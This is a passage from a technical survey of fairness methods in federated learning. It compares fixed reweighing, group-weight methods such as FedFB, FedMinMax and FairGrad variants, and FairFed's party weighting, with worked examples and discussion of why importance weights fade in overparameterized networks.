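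Global weights can also become wrong when parties join or leave. If Party B leaves the federation in the example, the correct global weight for high-earning women rises from 1.27 to 2.0. Abay and colleagues therefore say that global weights do not apply to federations with changing membership. Local weights avoid this problem, but they depend on small counts. At the party with about four high-earning women, one more or fewer would change their weight by a fifth or more.

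As *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out, the training method has to be able to use the weights. For methods that cannot, Kamiran and Calders propose drawing a new training set in which the numbers of records reflect the weights. This resampling can behave differently from weighting in a large neural network.

### Do record weights still work in large networks?

Outside fairness research, multiplying the losses of some records is usually called importance weighting. It clearly affects a small model, which has to make mistakes somewhere, because the weights determine which mistakes add most to the loss. A large network may be able to classify every training record correctly, and then it doesn't have to trade mistakes on some records for mistakes on others.

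Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the predictions. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on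 Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

The reason lies in the shape of the usual loss, cross-entropy. Once the model classifies a record correctly, the loss on that record is approximately $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ grows as the model becomes more confident. A weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. After the network has classified everything correctly, training continues to lower the loss by increasing all the margins. A reduction of 0.69 matters when the margin is 1, but hardly at all when it is 50.

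Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a precise version of this for linear models. If a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, training converges to the same boundary whatever the weights are, and the weights affect only how quickly it does so. If no such boundary exists, the weights also affect the final solution. Whether the model can fit all of its training records therefore matters more than how many parameters it has.

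Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to methods that keep changing the weights during training. These methods also end up close to ordinary unweighted training when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

There are several ways to preserve the effect.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small image network on two common classes with 100 images each and two rare classes with 10 each. Without weights, the network had learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40, but only began to tell the rare ones apart at around step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, unweighted training takes about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long to learn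 to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Suitable weights remove this delay, but weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution in the model, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They were uneasy about using L2 regularization this way because the effect of a weight of 2 then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. Recent work on much larger models still relies on it. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adjusts group weights in a language model with 3 billion parameters, stronger regularization lowered the loss on new data for all nine groups and narrowed the range of losses between groups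 from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

**Changing the loss.** Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their effect because of the exponential shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss on a correctly classified record with margin $m$ is $1/m$ instead, a weight of 2 makes it $2/m = 1/(m/2)$, which is equivalent to halving the margin, however large it is.

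They tested a loss of this kind on celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. The four combinations of sex and hair colour had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 training images, so the weights served much the same purpose as in reweighing. When the networks fitted all the training images, weights made little difference with cross-entropy but clearly raised accuracy on balanced test data with the new loss. Squaring the weights helped further. Across their experiments, the new loss outperformed weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9%.

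**Retrain only the last layer.** The last layer of a network has relatively few parameters, so it often cannot fit all the records used to retrain it. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work in this case but have to be stronger than usual. For a rare class that makes up a share $\pi$ of the records, the usual weight is $(1-\pi)/\pi$. If $\delta$ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of records, the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates in their mathematical model is

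$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

With 1,000 records, 200 inputs and a rare class of 200 people, the usual weight is 4 but the right one is 7. If $\delta$ is $2\pi$ or more, no weight is large enough. The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but in tests on photographs, scarcer data also tended to require larger weights. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) finds that improving results for the worst-served group may not require training a full network on weighted data.

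Resampling is another option. Stromberg and colleagues note that discarding records from the common class can still help when a model separates the data completely and weights no longer work. However, a party with few women would have to discard most of its records of men.

Memorization is a problem for other fairness methods too. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes an "illusion of fairness" in which a network that makes no mistakes on its training data has equal error rates there, so a penalty on unequal errors has no effect. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) and *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) also find that fairness on training data often fails to carry over to new people. A party that checks its gap only on its training records may therefore miss a gap that appears on new people.

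Abay and colleagues' experiments could not have shown any of this. The four inputs they used for Adult allow at most a few hundred combinations, shared among tens of thousands of people. Many people with identical inputs have different labels, so no model, however large, could classify all of them correctly, and the weights were bound to keep their effect.

Chang and Shokri's successful trial of reweighing is a somewhat harder test because their network has more parameters than each party has training records. But the shared model had to fit the records of all 51 parties, which are almost certainly too many for such a small network to memorize. Memorization is a greater risk for hospitals that train an image network with millions of parameters on a few thousand scans. A party can check for it by measuring accuracy on its own training records. If accuracy approaches 100%, the weights are probably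 losing their influence, and the parties should consider stopping earlier or regularizing more strongly. The number of local passes also matters, since a model is most likely to memorize a small party's few high-earning women when that party trains it for a long time between averages.

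## Weights on groups that are adjusted during training

Reweighing fixes its weights before training. Another family of methods measures each group's results during training and changes the group's weight from round to round. In most of these methods, a "group" is a combination of sex and true label, such as high-earning women, because the effect on fairness depends on which kind of mistake the model makes.

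### FedFB

In *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) based their method, FedFB, on FairBatch, which was designed for pooled data. FairBatch alternates between training a model on weighted losses and adjusting the weights according to how unfair that model is. In FedFB, the parties do the training and the server adjusts the weights.

For demographic parity, the server needs to know how much more often one group receives the favourable prediction than another. FedFB estimates this from losses. Let $N_a$ be the number of people in group $a$ at all parties together and $N_{0,a}$ the number of low earners among them. Let $L'_{y,a}$ be the total loss on the group's records with label $y$, divided by $N_a$. If group 0 is the reference group, the surrogate for unfairness is

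$$F_a = \left(L'_{0,a} - L'_{1,a}\right) - \left(L'_{0,0} - L'_{1,0}\right) + \frac{N_{0,0}}{N_0} - \frac{N_{0,a}}{N_a}.$$

Suppose every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction a loss of 0. Then $L'_{0,a}$ is the share of the group that wrongly receives the favourable prediction, $L'_{1,a}$ is the share that is wrongly denied it, and $F_a$ is exactly group $a$'s share of favourable predictions minus the reference group's. But training needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so $F_a$ only approximates this difference. If the model becomes more confident in a few of its mistakes, $F_a$ can change a lot even if no prediction changes.

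One round runs as follows.

1. The server sends every party the shared model and one coefficient, $\lambda_a$, for each group.
2. Each party trains on its own records, using its part of the weighted loss
$$\sum_a \left[\lambda_a L'_{0,a} + \left(\frac{2N_a}{n} - \lambda_a\right) L'_{1,a}\right].$$
3. Each party returns its model together with its own contribution to each $F_a$, computed from its group losses and the group sizes for the whole federation.
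4. The server averages the models and adds up the contributions. It then sets $\mu_a = F_a$ for every group except the reference group, whose $\mu_0$ is minus the sum of the others, and moves each coefficient by a step of size $\alpha$:
$$\lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a + \alpha\,\frac{\mu_a}{\lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

The server sends the new coefficients to the clients with the averaged model to begin the next round. The coefficients start at $\lambda_a = N_a/n$, so the weighted loss initially equals the plain average over all records, as in FedAvg.

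This example of one update uses the invented test of 100 women and 100 men from the first section, with the people divided between two banks. Each mistake counts as a loss of 1, and women are the reference group.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-earning women wrongly predicted "yes" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| High-earning women missed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Low-earning men wrongly predicted "yes" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
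| High-earning men missed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Contribution to $F$ for men | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Bank 1's contribution is (0.04 − 0.05) − (0.03 − 0.06) + 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.22. Both contributions include the constant 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the server subtracts it once from the total and gets 0.23, which is the demographic parity gap in the original table.

Both coefficients start at 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the women's coefficient falls by 0.05/√2 to 0.465 and the men's rises to 0.535. These coefficients weight the low earners of each sex, and the high earners' weights move the other way. A high-earning woman now counts 1.07 times as much as in FedAvg and a low-earning woman 0.93 times, while for men the figures are reversed. The next model will therefore predict "yes" somewhat more readily for women and less readily for men.

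Like reweighing, FedFB for demographic parity shifts weight between the labels within each sex, but it uses the model's results to determine how far the weights move. Women's total weight falls from 100 to about 96, because there are four times as many low earners as high earners among them. The formal problem keeps each coefficient between 0 and $2N_a/n$, so a record's weight can at most double and cannot become negative.

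For equal opportunity, FedFB changes only the weights of high earners and compares their average losses directly. In the example, these are 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men. One update with the same $\alpha$ multiplies the weight of high-earning women by 1.5 and that of high-earning men by 0.75. The weights change more because the same step acts on smaller coefficients, so an $\alpha$ that suits one measure may be far too large for another. For equalized odds, the server keeps separate coefficients for high and low earners.

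### What FedFB's theorem assumes

Zeng and colleagues prove that the coefficients converge to values that minimise the squared surrogate, $\sum_a F_a^2$. The proof first holds the coefficients fixed, which leaves an ordinary weighted training problem. Known results for FedAvg imply that the shared model gets as close as desired to that problem's solution after enough rounds. The server can therefore calculate $F$ almost exactly for these coefficients, and the update moves the coefficients in a direction that reduces unfairness.

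The theorem covers only two groups. The algorithm accepts more, but the proof relies on the fact that, with two groups, both coefficients always move by $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$ in opposite directions and $F$ affects only which one rises, so a gap of 0.23 and a gap of 0.001 lead to equally long steps. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero because the coefficients would otherwise keep jumping back and forth across the right values. The steps must also add up to infinity so that the coefficients can reach those values from any starting point.

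The theorem requires the number of training rounds between coefficient updates to go to infinity first, and then the number of updates. In practice, Zeng and colleagues update the coefficients every round to save computation, so the server measures the unfairness of a model that has barely adjusted to the previous coefficients. The theorem also assumes that each party's loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that the gradients are bounded. Even the neural network in their main experiments, which has only four hidden neurons, does not meet the convexity condition.

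The theorem gives a reason to expect the update to move in the right direction, but it does not guarantee the result of a run. It concerns the surrogate rather than the gap itself, and it does not cover accuracy. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has no demographic parity gap, and FedFB can end up close to such a model. On a bank marketing data set, FedFB reached a gap of 0.000 with an accuracy of 88.3%, almost exactly the share of "no" labels. FairBatch on the pooled records had the same gap and accuracy, so federated training was not the cause.

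### FedMinMax and the worst-off group

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models*, have a different aim. Their method, FedMinMax, looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_a r_a(\theta),$$

where $r_a$ is the average loss of group $a$. For suitable losses and classes of models, this is equivalent to a game in which the server picks weights $\mu_a$ that add up to 1 and make $\sum_a \mu_a r_a$ as large as possible, while the parties train the model to make it as small as possible.

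Each group's weight $\mu_a$ starts at the group's share of all records, $\rho_a$. In each round, the server sends the parties the model and the factors $\mu_a/\rho_a$. Each party takes one gradient step on its whole data set, with each record's loss multiplied by its group's factor, and returns its updated model and the average loss of each group it holds. The server averages the models with FedAvg's usual party weights. It then adds $\eta$ times each group's loss to that group's $\mu_a$ and replaces the resulting group weights with the nearest set that is nonnegative and sums to 1. The final output is the average of the models from all rounds.

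The same 200 people can be divided into four groups by sex and income, as Papadaki and colleagues do for the Adult dataset. The error rates are 50% for high-earning women, 30% for high-earning men, 15% for other men and 5% for other women. With $\eta = 0.1$, the server adds 0.05, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 to the groups' weights. These additions sum to 0.1, so the server then subtracts 0.025 from each weight to keep the total unchanged. The weight of high-earning women rises from 0.10 to 0.125, so each of them counts 1.25 times as much as before.

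| | Reweighing | FedFB, one update | FedMinMax, one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Other women | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| High-earning men | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Other men | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The step sizes are arbitrary, so only the directions are comparable. Reweighing and FedFB reduce the weight of high-earning men, because men receive too many favourable predictions compared with women. FedMinMax slightly increases it, because the model makes many mistakes about high-earning men too.

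Closing a gap and minimising the largest loss can favour different models. If one model has a loss of 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men and another has 0.30 for both, a method that only closes gaps would select the second, although it helps nobody, a result known as levelling down. To avoid unnecessary harm, Papadaki and colleagues require every group's weight to be at least some small $\varepsilon$, although their algorithm as printed allows weights of zero. If the men's weight were zero, the training objective would have the same value for both models. With this approach, a large gap may remain if nothing can reduce the women's loss further. The better-off group can also lose a lot for a small improvement elsewhere: on synthetic data, the worse-off group's loss fell from 0.487 with FedAvg to 0.451, while the other group's rose from 0.214 to 0.310.

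The choice of groups matters more in FedMinMax than in FedFB. If the groups in the example were women and men, FedMinMax would give men more weight than women, because the model is wrong about 21% of men and only 14% of women. Using the four combined groups at least strongly discourages predicting "no" for everyone, since that would be wrong about every high earner.

The convergence result depends on the single gradient step, because averaging after one step matches centralized training exactly. Papadaki and colleagues use this to prove that FedMinMax produces the same model as its centralized version if both use the same starting model, learning rates and number of rounds, and if all parties take part in every round. Any guarantee for the centralized version therefore also holds for FedMinMax, including an earlier theorem on convergence to the minimax solution.

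That theorem assumes a procedure that returns a nearly optimal model for whatever weights the server picks, and one gradient step generally doesn't do this. The equivalence with centralized training still holds, but convergence to the minimax solution is much less certain for neural networks. The formulation also assumes that people in the same group are alike across parties, which is doubtful for women in different states.

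*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022), by the same team, tests FedMinMax with up to ten groups and compares it with a variant that gives each group a separate weight at each party. With 40 parties that all held images from every group, the largest group loss on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects, was 0.351 with shared weights and 0.381 with separate ones. With ten parties, the losses were closer, at 0.352 and 0.358. Separate weights do worse with many parties because each weight then depends on few records.

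Papadaki and colleagues also prove when weights on parties can replace weights on groups. If the parties' shares of women range from 20% to 60%, party weights can give women any total weight in that range but none outside it, a limit that weights on groups do not have. If women make up one-third of every party, changing the party weights does not change women's total weight.

### Why FairGrad is hard to use in a federation

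FairGrad, which Maheshwari and Perrot introduced in 2023 for pooled data, updates its weights after every gradient step. It uses the groups' actual error rates, so it doesn't depend on a smooth surrogate as FedFB does. For each group $k$, it calculates a fairness level $F_k$ (different from FedFB's $F_a$) that is positive if the group is advantaged and negative if it is disadvantaged. The weights depend on the running sum of the fairness levels, so a group that remains advantaged keeps losing weight.

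Accuracy parity, a simple case, requires equal error rates for women and men. In the invented table, the error rate is 14% for women, 21% for men and 17.5% overall, so women have a fairness level of +0.035 and men −0.035. Both sexes start with a weight of 0.5. If the weights' learning rate is 1, each update moves 0.035 from women to men. If the error rates stayed the same, the women's weight would fall below zero after 15 updates, and training would then push up the loss on women's records.

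*Fairness-aware Reweighting in Federated Learning* (Andrey, Erraji and Perrot) adapts FairGrad to federated training. Strictly applied, FairGrad needs two exchanges with the server for every gradient step. In one, the parties report their error rates and receive new weights, and in the other, they send their updates and receive the new model. A party with 51,200 records and batches of 512 takes 100 steps to go through its data once, which would require 200 exchanges. Using the error rates from the previous step would merge the two exchanges into one, but the parties and the server would still exchange the whole model after every step.

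The obvious remedy is to let parties take many local steps with fixed weights, as in FedAvg. Andrey and colleagues tried this with a linear model on 2018 census income data from the five most populous US states, divided among five parties. The sensitive attribute was race (Black or white). They tested four ways of dividing the data and four fairness measures, running each combination 20 times.

The models became fair but almost useless. Accuracy and fairness fluctuated for a few rounds, and then accuracy dropped towards 60.79%, the accuracy of a model that predicts a low income for everyone. For every fairness measure except accuracy parity, accuracy was at most 66%, and the model correctly identified fewer than 15% of the high earners.

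Andrey and colleagues suspect that the negative weights cause this. The usual losses have no upper limit, so a party can keep reducing a negatively weighted loss by making worse predictions. The server can correct this quickly when parties take one step at a time, but if they make a full pass over their data between corrections, their models may move far in different directions. The weights then settle at values where this no longer happens, with nearly all of the weight on groups that have the majority label.

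Their alternative, Fed-FairGrad-Convex, never subtracts a loss. If a group's weight is negative, the parties train on its records with the *opposite* labels and use the size of the weight:

$$\sum_k \left( L_k(h)\,\frac{|w_k| + w_k}{2\lVert w \rVert} + L_k(1-h)\,\frac{|w_k| - w_k}{2\lVert w \rVert} \right)$$

Here $h$ is the model's predicted probability of a high income, and $L_k$ is the average loss of group $k$. The second term disappears when $w_k$ is positive, and the first disappears when it is negative. If high-earning men have a weight of −0.2 and $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, the parties train on those men as if they were low earners with a weight of 0.2. For a linear model, each party's loss is then convex, so taking many local steps no longer pushes the model towards unlimited errors. The server updates the weights once per round with $w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta F_k$.

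This version was the only one in the comparison that achieved fairness in all 16 settings. Its accuracy was above 75% in 14 of them, while FedAvg usually exceeded 78%. It generally converged in fewer than 150 rounds.

The result is promising, but it does not prove that negative weights caused the collapse, because the convex version also starts differently. It gives every combination of race and income equal weight, however small the group, whereas FairGrad starts with the groups' shares of the records. FedFB also collapsed in the same tests, although its weights cannot become negative if the software enforces their limits. For demographic parity, it ended below 64% accuracy. Andrey and colleagues tried several step sizes on evenly divided data and could not explain FedFB's collapse. Near-constant predictions may simply be an easy way to close most gaps, and several kinds of unstable training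 may lead to them.

### Limits and local weights in newer methods

*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how large a gap to allow, for example 0.05 across the federation and 0.10 at each party, whereas the methods described so far try to eliminate a gap or minimise a loss. The server keeps multipliers for the global limits, and each party keeps its own for its local limits. Each multiplier increases the penalty for violating its limit, up to a maximum size.

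The multipliers determine a table of costs for each group at each party, with one cost for every combination of true and predicted label. Each party's loss combines the true label with the other labels according to these costs. For example, training may treat a high-earning man mostly as a high earner and partly as a low earner. This resembles the label reversal in Fed-FairGrad-Convex, but is gradual and differs from party to party. FedFACT also handles more than two labels. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the remaining error can take four times as many rounds.

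*FedPF* (2025) also caps its multipliers, but applies them to a fairness penalty that each party adds to its own loss. The server combines the parties' objectives to pursue fairness across the federation as well.

*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) also focuses on the worst-off group, but gives each party its own set of weights. An adversary at each party increases the weights of groups that fare badly there, within a limit on how far the weights may move. It may only put weight on groups in that party's data, because weight on an absent group would use up the allowed change without affecting training. The method reached 72.37% accuracy for the worst group on Colored MNIST, a set of digits with misleading colours. Papadaki and colleagues' comparison suggests that separate weights become unreliable when each party has few records per group, so tests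 with small parties would be useful, as would tests on data about people.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it optimises | Communication | Groups | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedFB | A surrogate for the chosen gap | Model and one or more numbers per group each round, with many local steps | Any number | Convergence of the coefficients for two groups, with convex losses and both limits |
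| FedMinMax | The largest group loss | Model and group losses after every gradient step | Any number, tested with up to ten | Same model as centralized training, whose guarantees carry over |
| Federated FairGrad | The chosen gap, from error rates | Two exchanges per gradient step, or per round with local steps | Any number, tested with four | No convergence result |
| Fed-FairGrad-Convex | The chosen gap, from error rates | Two exchanges per round, with many local steps | Any number, tested with four | No convergence result |
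| FedFACT | Accuracy, within limits on global and local gaps | Global multipliers go to the parties during training, local ones stay with them | Any number | Convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ |

The first three methods show a tradeoff between theoretical guarantees and savings in communication. FedMinMax has the clearest guarantee because it doesn't use local steps, the main advantage of FedAvg. FedFB allows local steps, but its proof requires far more rounds between updates than anyone would run. FairGrad worked on pooled data with continual updates but failed when updates became rare. A few hospitals training a small model could probably communicate after every step. With a large model, the parties will need local steps and should check that accuracy hasn't dropped to that of a model that always makes the same prediction.

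Memorization is again a problem with large networks. If the model fits every training record, all group losses approach zero and FedMinMax's weights stop changing. FedFB's coefficients for demographic parity keep changing, because even a perfect model would have a gap in the example, but the new weights would have little effect on the model. Training losses can be low even when there are gaps between groups on new people, so parties could report losses on records they keep out of training. A party with only a few high-earning women would then have even fewer to train on.

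## Weights on parties when their models are averaged

Party weights change only the server's average, so each party can train its model by any method. The best-known such method for group fairness is FairFed, which Ezzeldin and colleagues designed to run on top of local debiasing. Each party corrects its own training, with reweighing or any other method, and FairFed sets the weight of each resulting model in the average.

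### How FairFed sets the weights

The weights start at FedAvg's values. If the aim is equal opportunity, one round runs as follows.

1. Each party tests the current shared model on its own records and calculates the equal opportunity difference there, $F_k$. This is the shared model's gap at that party, not the gap of the party's standalone model.
2. The parties jointly calculate the global gap, $F$. Each one divides the number of high-earning women whom the model correctly identifies at that party by the number of high-earning women in the whole federation, and subtracts the same fraction for men. These contributions add up exactly to $F$. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation gives the server the sum without the single contributions.
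3. Each party calculates its distance from the global gap, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$, and the server obtains the average distance $\bar\Delta$ in the same way.
4. Each party's weight changes according to whether its distance is above or below the average:
$$p_k \leftarrow p_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$$
5. The parties train with their local debiasing, and the server averages their models with the new weights.

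Ezzeldin and colleagues call $\beta$ the fairness budget. With $\beta = 0$ the weights never change and FairFed is the same as FedAvg. Most of their tests use $\beta = 1$.

Suppose three parties each start with a weight of 1/3, the global gap is −0.10 and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gap | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Distance from the global gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
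| Distance minus the average (0.093) | −0.093 | −0.013 | 0.107 |
| New weight | 0.427 | 0.347 | 0.227 |

The formula gives more weight to parties whose local gap is closer to the global gap, whether or not the model is fair there. Party 2 therefore ends up with less weight than Party 1, even though the model is nearly fair at Party 2 and women at Party 1 are at the same disadvantage as in the federation as a whole. A party with a local gap of −0.18 would get the same weight as Party 2, because its gap is also 0.08 away from the global gap. If the gap were −0.30 at every party and globally, all distances would be zero and no weight would change. The weights stop changing only when all parties are equally far from the global gap, which can happen whether that gap is large or small.

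The equal opportunity difference can't be calculated for a party without any high-earning women or without any high-earning men, so FairFed uses a crude substitute, the distance between the party's accuracy and the federation's average accuracy. With the accuracies Ding and colleagues found on Adult, a typical party with only women would be almost 8 percentage points from the average and a typical party with only men about 4, so the substitute would move weight from women to men.

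### Why agreement with the global gap earns weight

Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on local debiasing for the correction itself. If the shared model disadvantages women at Party 1 as much as it does overall, a correction that works for Party 1 should also work for the federation. Party 2 has almost nothing to correct, so its update may do little for women at other parties. Party 3 may correct too much.

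This reasoning applies to debiasing methods that respond to the model's current gap, such as FairBatch. It applies less well to reweighing, which calculates its weights from a party's label counts. Party 2 might therefore apply a stronger correction than Party 1 even though the shared model is already nearly fair on Party 2's data.

One of their tests on Adult supports the claim that local debiasing accounts for most of the reduction in the gap between groups. They let only some of the parties reweigh their records, while FairFed set the party weights as usual. The gap widened as fewer parties reweighed. At least 40% of the parties had to reweigh before FairFed outperformed ordinary FedAvg with local reweighing, and more than 60% before it also outperformed global reweighing. They conclude that the party weights alone are not sufficient.

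Another of their tests does not fit the explanation. They gave two parties only women and three parties only men, so local reweighing had no effect. FairFed still narrowed the gap by 27% compared with FedAvg, while global reweighing narrowed it by 15%. Since no party had a local gap to report, the accuracy fallback must have produced FairFed's improvement.

The way they divided the records may explain it. In the example they print, 64% of the people at one all-male party are high earners, against less than 1% at another. The shared model's accuracy at the first party is probably far from the average, so that party would get less weight and the model would predict "yes" less often for men. With less extreme parties, the fallback could just as well widen the gap.

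*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) tested FairFed without any local fairness correction. With five parties, the average equal opportunity gap fell from 0.209 to 0.150 on Adult. On Taiwanese credit card data, the gap rose from 0.161 to 0.190 and accuracy fell from 0.733 to 0.612. On a small German credit data set, FairFed gave the same results as FedAvg. The networks had memorized their training records, so every party reported a gap of about zero and FairFed never changed the weights.

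These tests used three runs with large differences between them, and they did not follow FairFed exactly. Trivedi and colleagues ignore the sign of each local gap and use a size-weighted average of the local gaps in place of the true global gap. If the model favours women by 0.10 at one party and men by 0.10 across the federation, their version calculates a difference of zero, while the original calculates 0.20. Their results still agree with Ezzeldin and colleagues' own finding that party weights alone are unreliable.

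An outside comparison from January 2025, *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, was more favourable to FairFed. Four parties with unevenly divided data had gaps of 0.106, 0.013, 0.044 and 0.098 with FedAvg, and 0.040, 0.008, 0.035 and 0.042 with FairFed. Average balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, barely changed (0.846 against 0.840). Training for 52 rounds took 25 minutes with FairFed and 18 with FedAvg.

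### What happens when a weight reaches zero

FairFed's changes to the weights accumulate from round to round. If the local gaps in the example stayed the same, Party 3's weight would fall by 0.107 each round, from 0.333 to 0.227, 0.120, 0.013 and −0.093. It would fall below zero after four rounds, or after 32 with $\beta = 0.1$. The gaps actually change as the model does, but a party's weight will eventually reach zero if its local gap stays further than average from the global gap.

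Ezzeldin and colleagues define party weights as nonnegative when they introduce the federated objective, but nothing in their update formula, algorithm or appendix keeps the weights from falling below zero. A negative weight would push the shared model away from that party's model. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the standard implementation replaces negative weights with zero. The fourth round in the example would then give Party 1 a weight of 0.65, Party 2 0.35 and Party 3 0.

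Small parties' weights reach zero first, because the amount subtracted does not depend on a party's size. Ezzeldin and colleagues report one division of Adult among five parties in which the largest has 29,967 records and the smallest 435, so their starting weights are 0.83 and 0.012. With $\beta = 1$, the smallest party drops out after one round if its distance is just 0.013 above the average. This could easily happen by chance, because its local gap depends on very few people. When party sizes are very unequal, FairFed may therefore increase the dominance of large parties, which it is meant to prevent.

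Dropping a party is particularly harmful if its records cover many of the people the method should protect, because those records have no influence on the model while the party is excluded. Trivedi and colleagues describe the exclusion as permanent, but the formula would restore some weight as soon as the party's distance fell below the average.

A simple way to avoid zero weights is to base each party's weight on its own gap instead of that gap's distance from the global gap. Trivedi and colleagues make the weight proportional to $\eta - |F_k|$, where $\eta$ is slightly above 1 so that no weight can reach zero. With $\eta = 1.01$, the three parties in the example get weights of 0.349, 0.379 and 0.272, and the party with the smallest gap now has the most weight. *Geometric Fairness-Aware Routing for Federated Edge Networks* (2026) uses a similar formula, $(1-\rho_k)\,n_k$, where $\rho_k$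 is a local inequality score between 0 and 1. This formula also gives larger parties more weight.

This ordering is easier to justify, but it has not led to consistently fairer models. When Trivedi and colleagues divided the Taiwanese data among ten parties that shared only part of their networks, their formula gave an average gap of 0.467, against 0.445 with equal weights, 0.426 with FedAvg and 0.382 with FairFed. They found no weighting method that was best on all the data sets.

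### FairFed's test on hospital staff

Most of FairFed's tests use artificial parties. FairFed nearly eliminated the gap between women and men in some divisions of the Adult dataset, and it narrowed a racial gap when the parties were US states. Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested it on TILES, a ten-week study of volunteers at a large Los Angeles hospital. The parties were three groups of nursing staff, and the model used signals from wearable sensors to predict whether a person's stress on a given day was above their own average.

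| Party | Records | Women | High-stress days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, day shift | 707 | 82% | 55% |
| Registered nurses, night shift | 609 | 77% | 43% |
| Certified nursing assistants | 244 | 61% | 35% |

Here, the true positive rate is the share of high-stress days that the model recognises.

| Method | Equal opportunity difference | Signed demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
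| FedAvg | −0.199 | −0.166 | 0.567 |
| FedAvg with local reweighing | −0.064 | −0.041 | 0.567 |
| FairFed with local reweighing | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.556 |

The gap almost disappears, and accuracy falls by 1.1 percentage points. (Ezzeldin and colleagues call this a 2.6% decrease, but it is about 1.9% of the original accuracy.) Local reweighing accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, without reducing accuracy, and the party weights account for the rest.

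All three models are poor, however. About 53% of the days are not high-stress days, so a model that never predicted high stress would be right that often. FairFed's model is less than 3 points more accurate. A model that guesses has no gap either, so a small gap is much less impressive here than in a model that predicts stress well.

The data set is also too small to measure the contribution of the party weights precisely. If stress is equally common among women and men in each job, there are only about 160 high-stress days from men. Even if all the records were used for testing, the standard error of an equal opportunity difference would be about 0.04, and repeated days from the same people make the real uncertainty larger. The improvement over FedAvg is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but the further change from −0.064 to 0.004 could be.

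### Weighting parties by their losses

Other methods give more weight to parties for which the model works badly, without looking at demographic groups at all. *Agnostic Federated Learning* starts from the objection that nobody knows whether future users will resemble the parties in proportion to their record counts. It therefore minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture of the parties' data:

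$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is now party $k$'s average loss, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. If every mixture is possible, the worst one puts all the weight on the party with the highest loss. In each step, training lowers the weighted loss and raises the weights of parties with high losses. FedMinMax later did the same with demographic groups in place of parties.

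With many small parties, this objective can overfit to whichever party has the least data. The theoretical guarantee in *Agnostic Federated Learning* depends on the size of the smallest party if all mixtures are allowed, so the paper adds a penalty that keeps the weights closer to the parties' shares of the records. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) instead pools parties into larger collections and protects those, because a single phone typically has only a few hundred records. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still assumes that the population is an unknown mixture of the parties' populations.

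The method in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, called q-FFL, is more gradual. It minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

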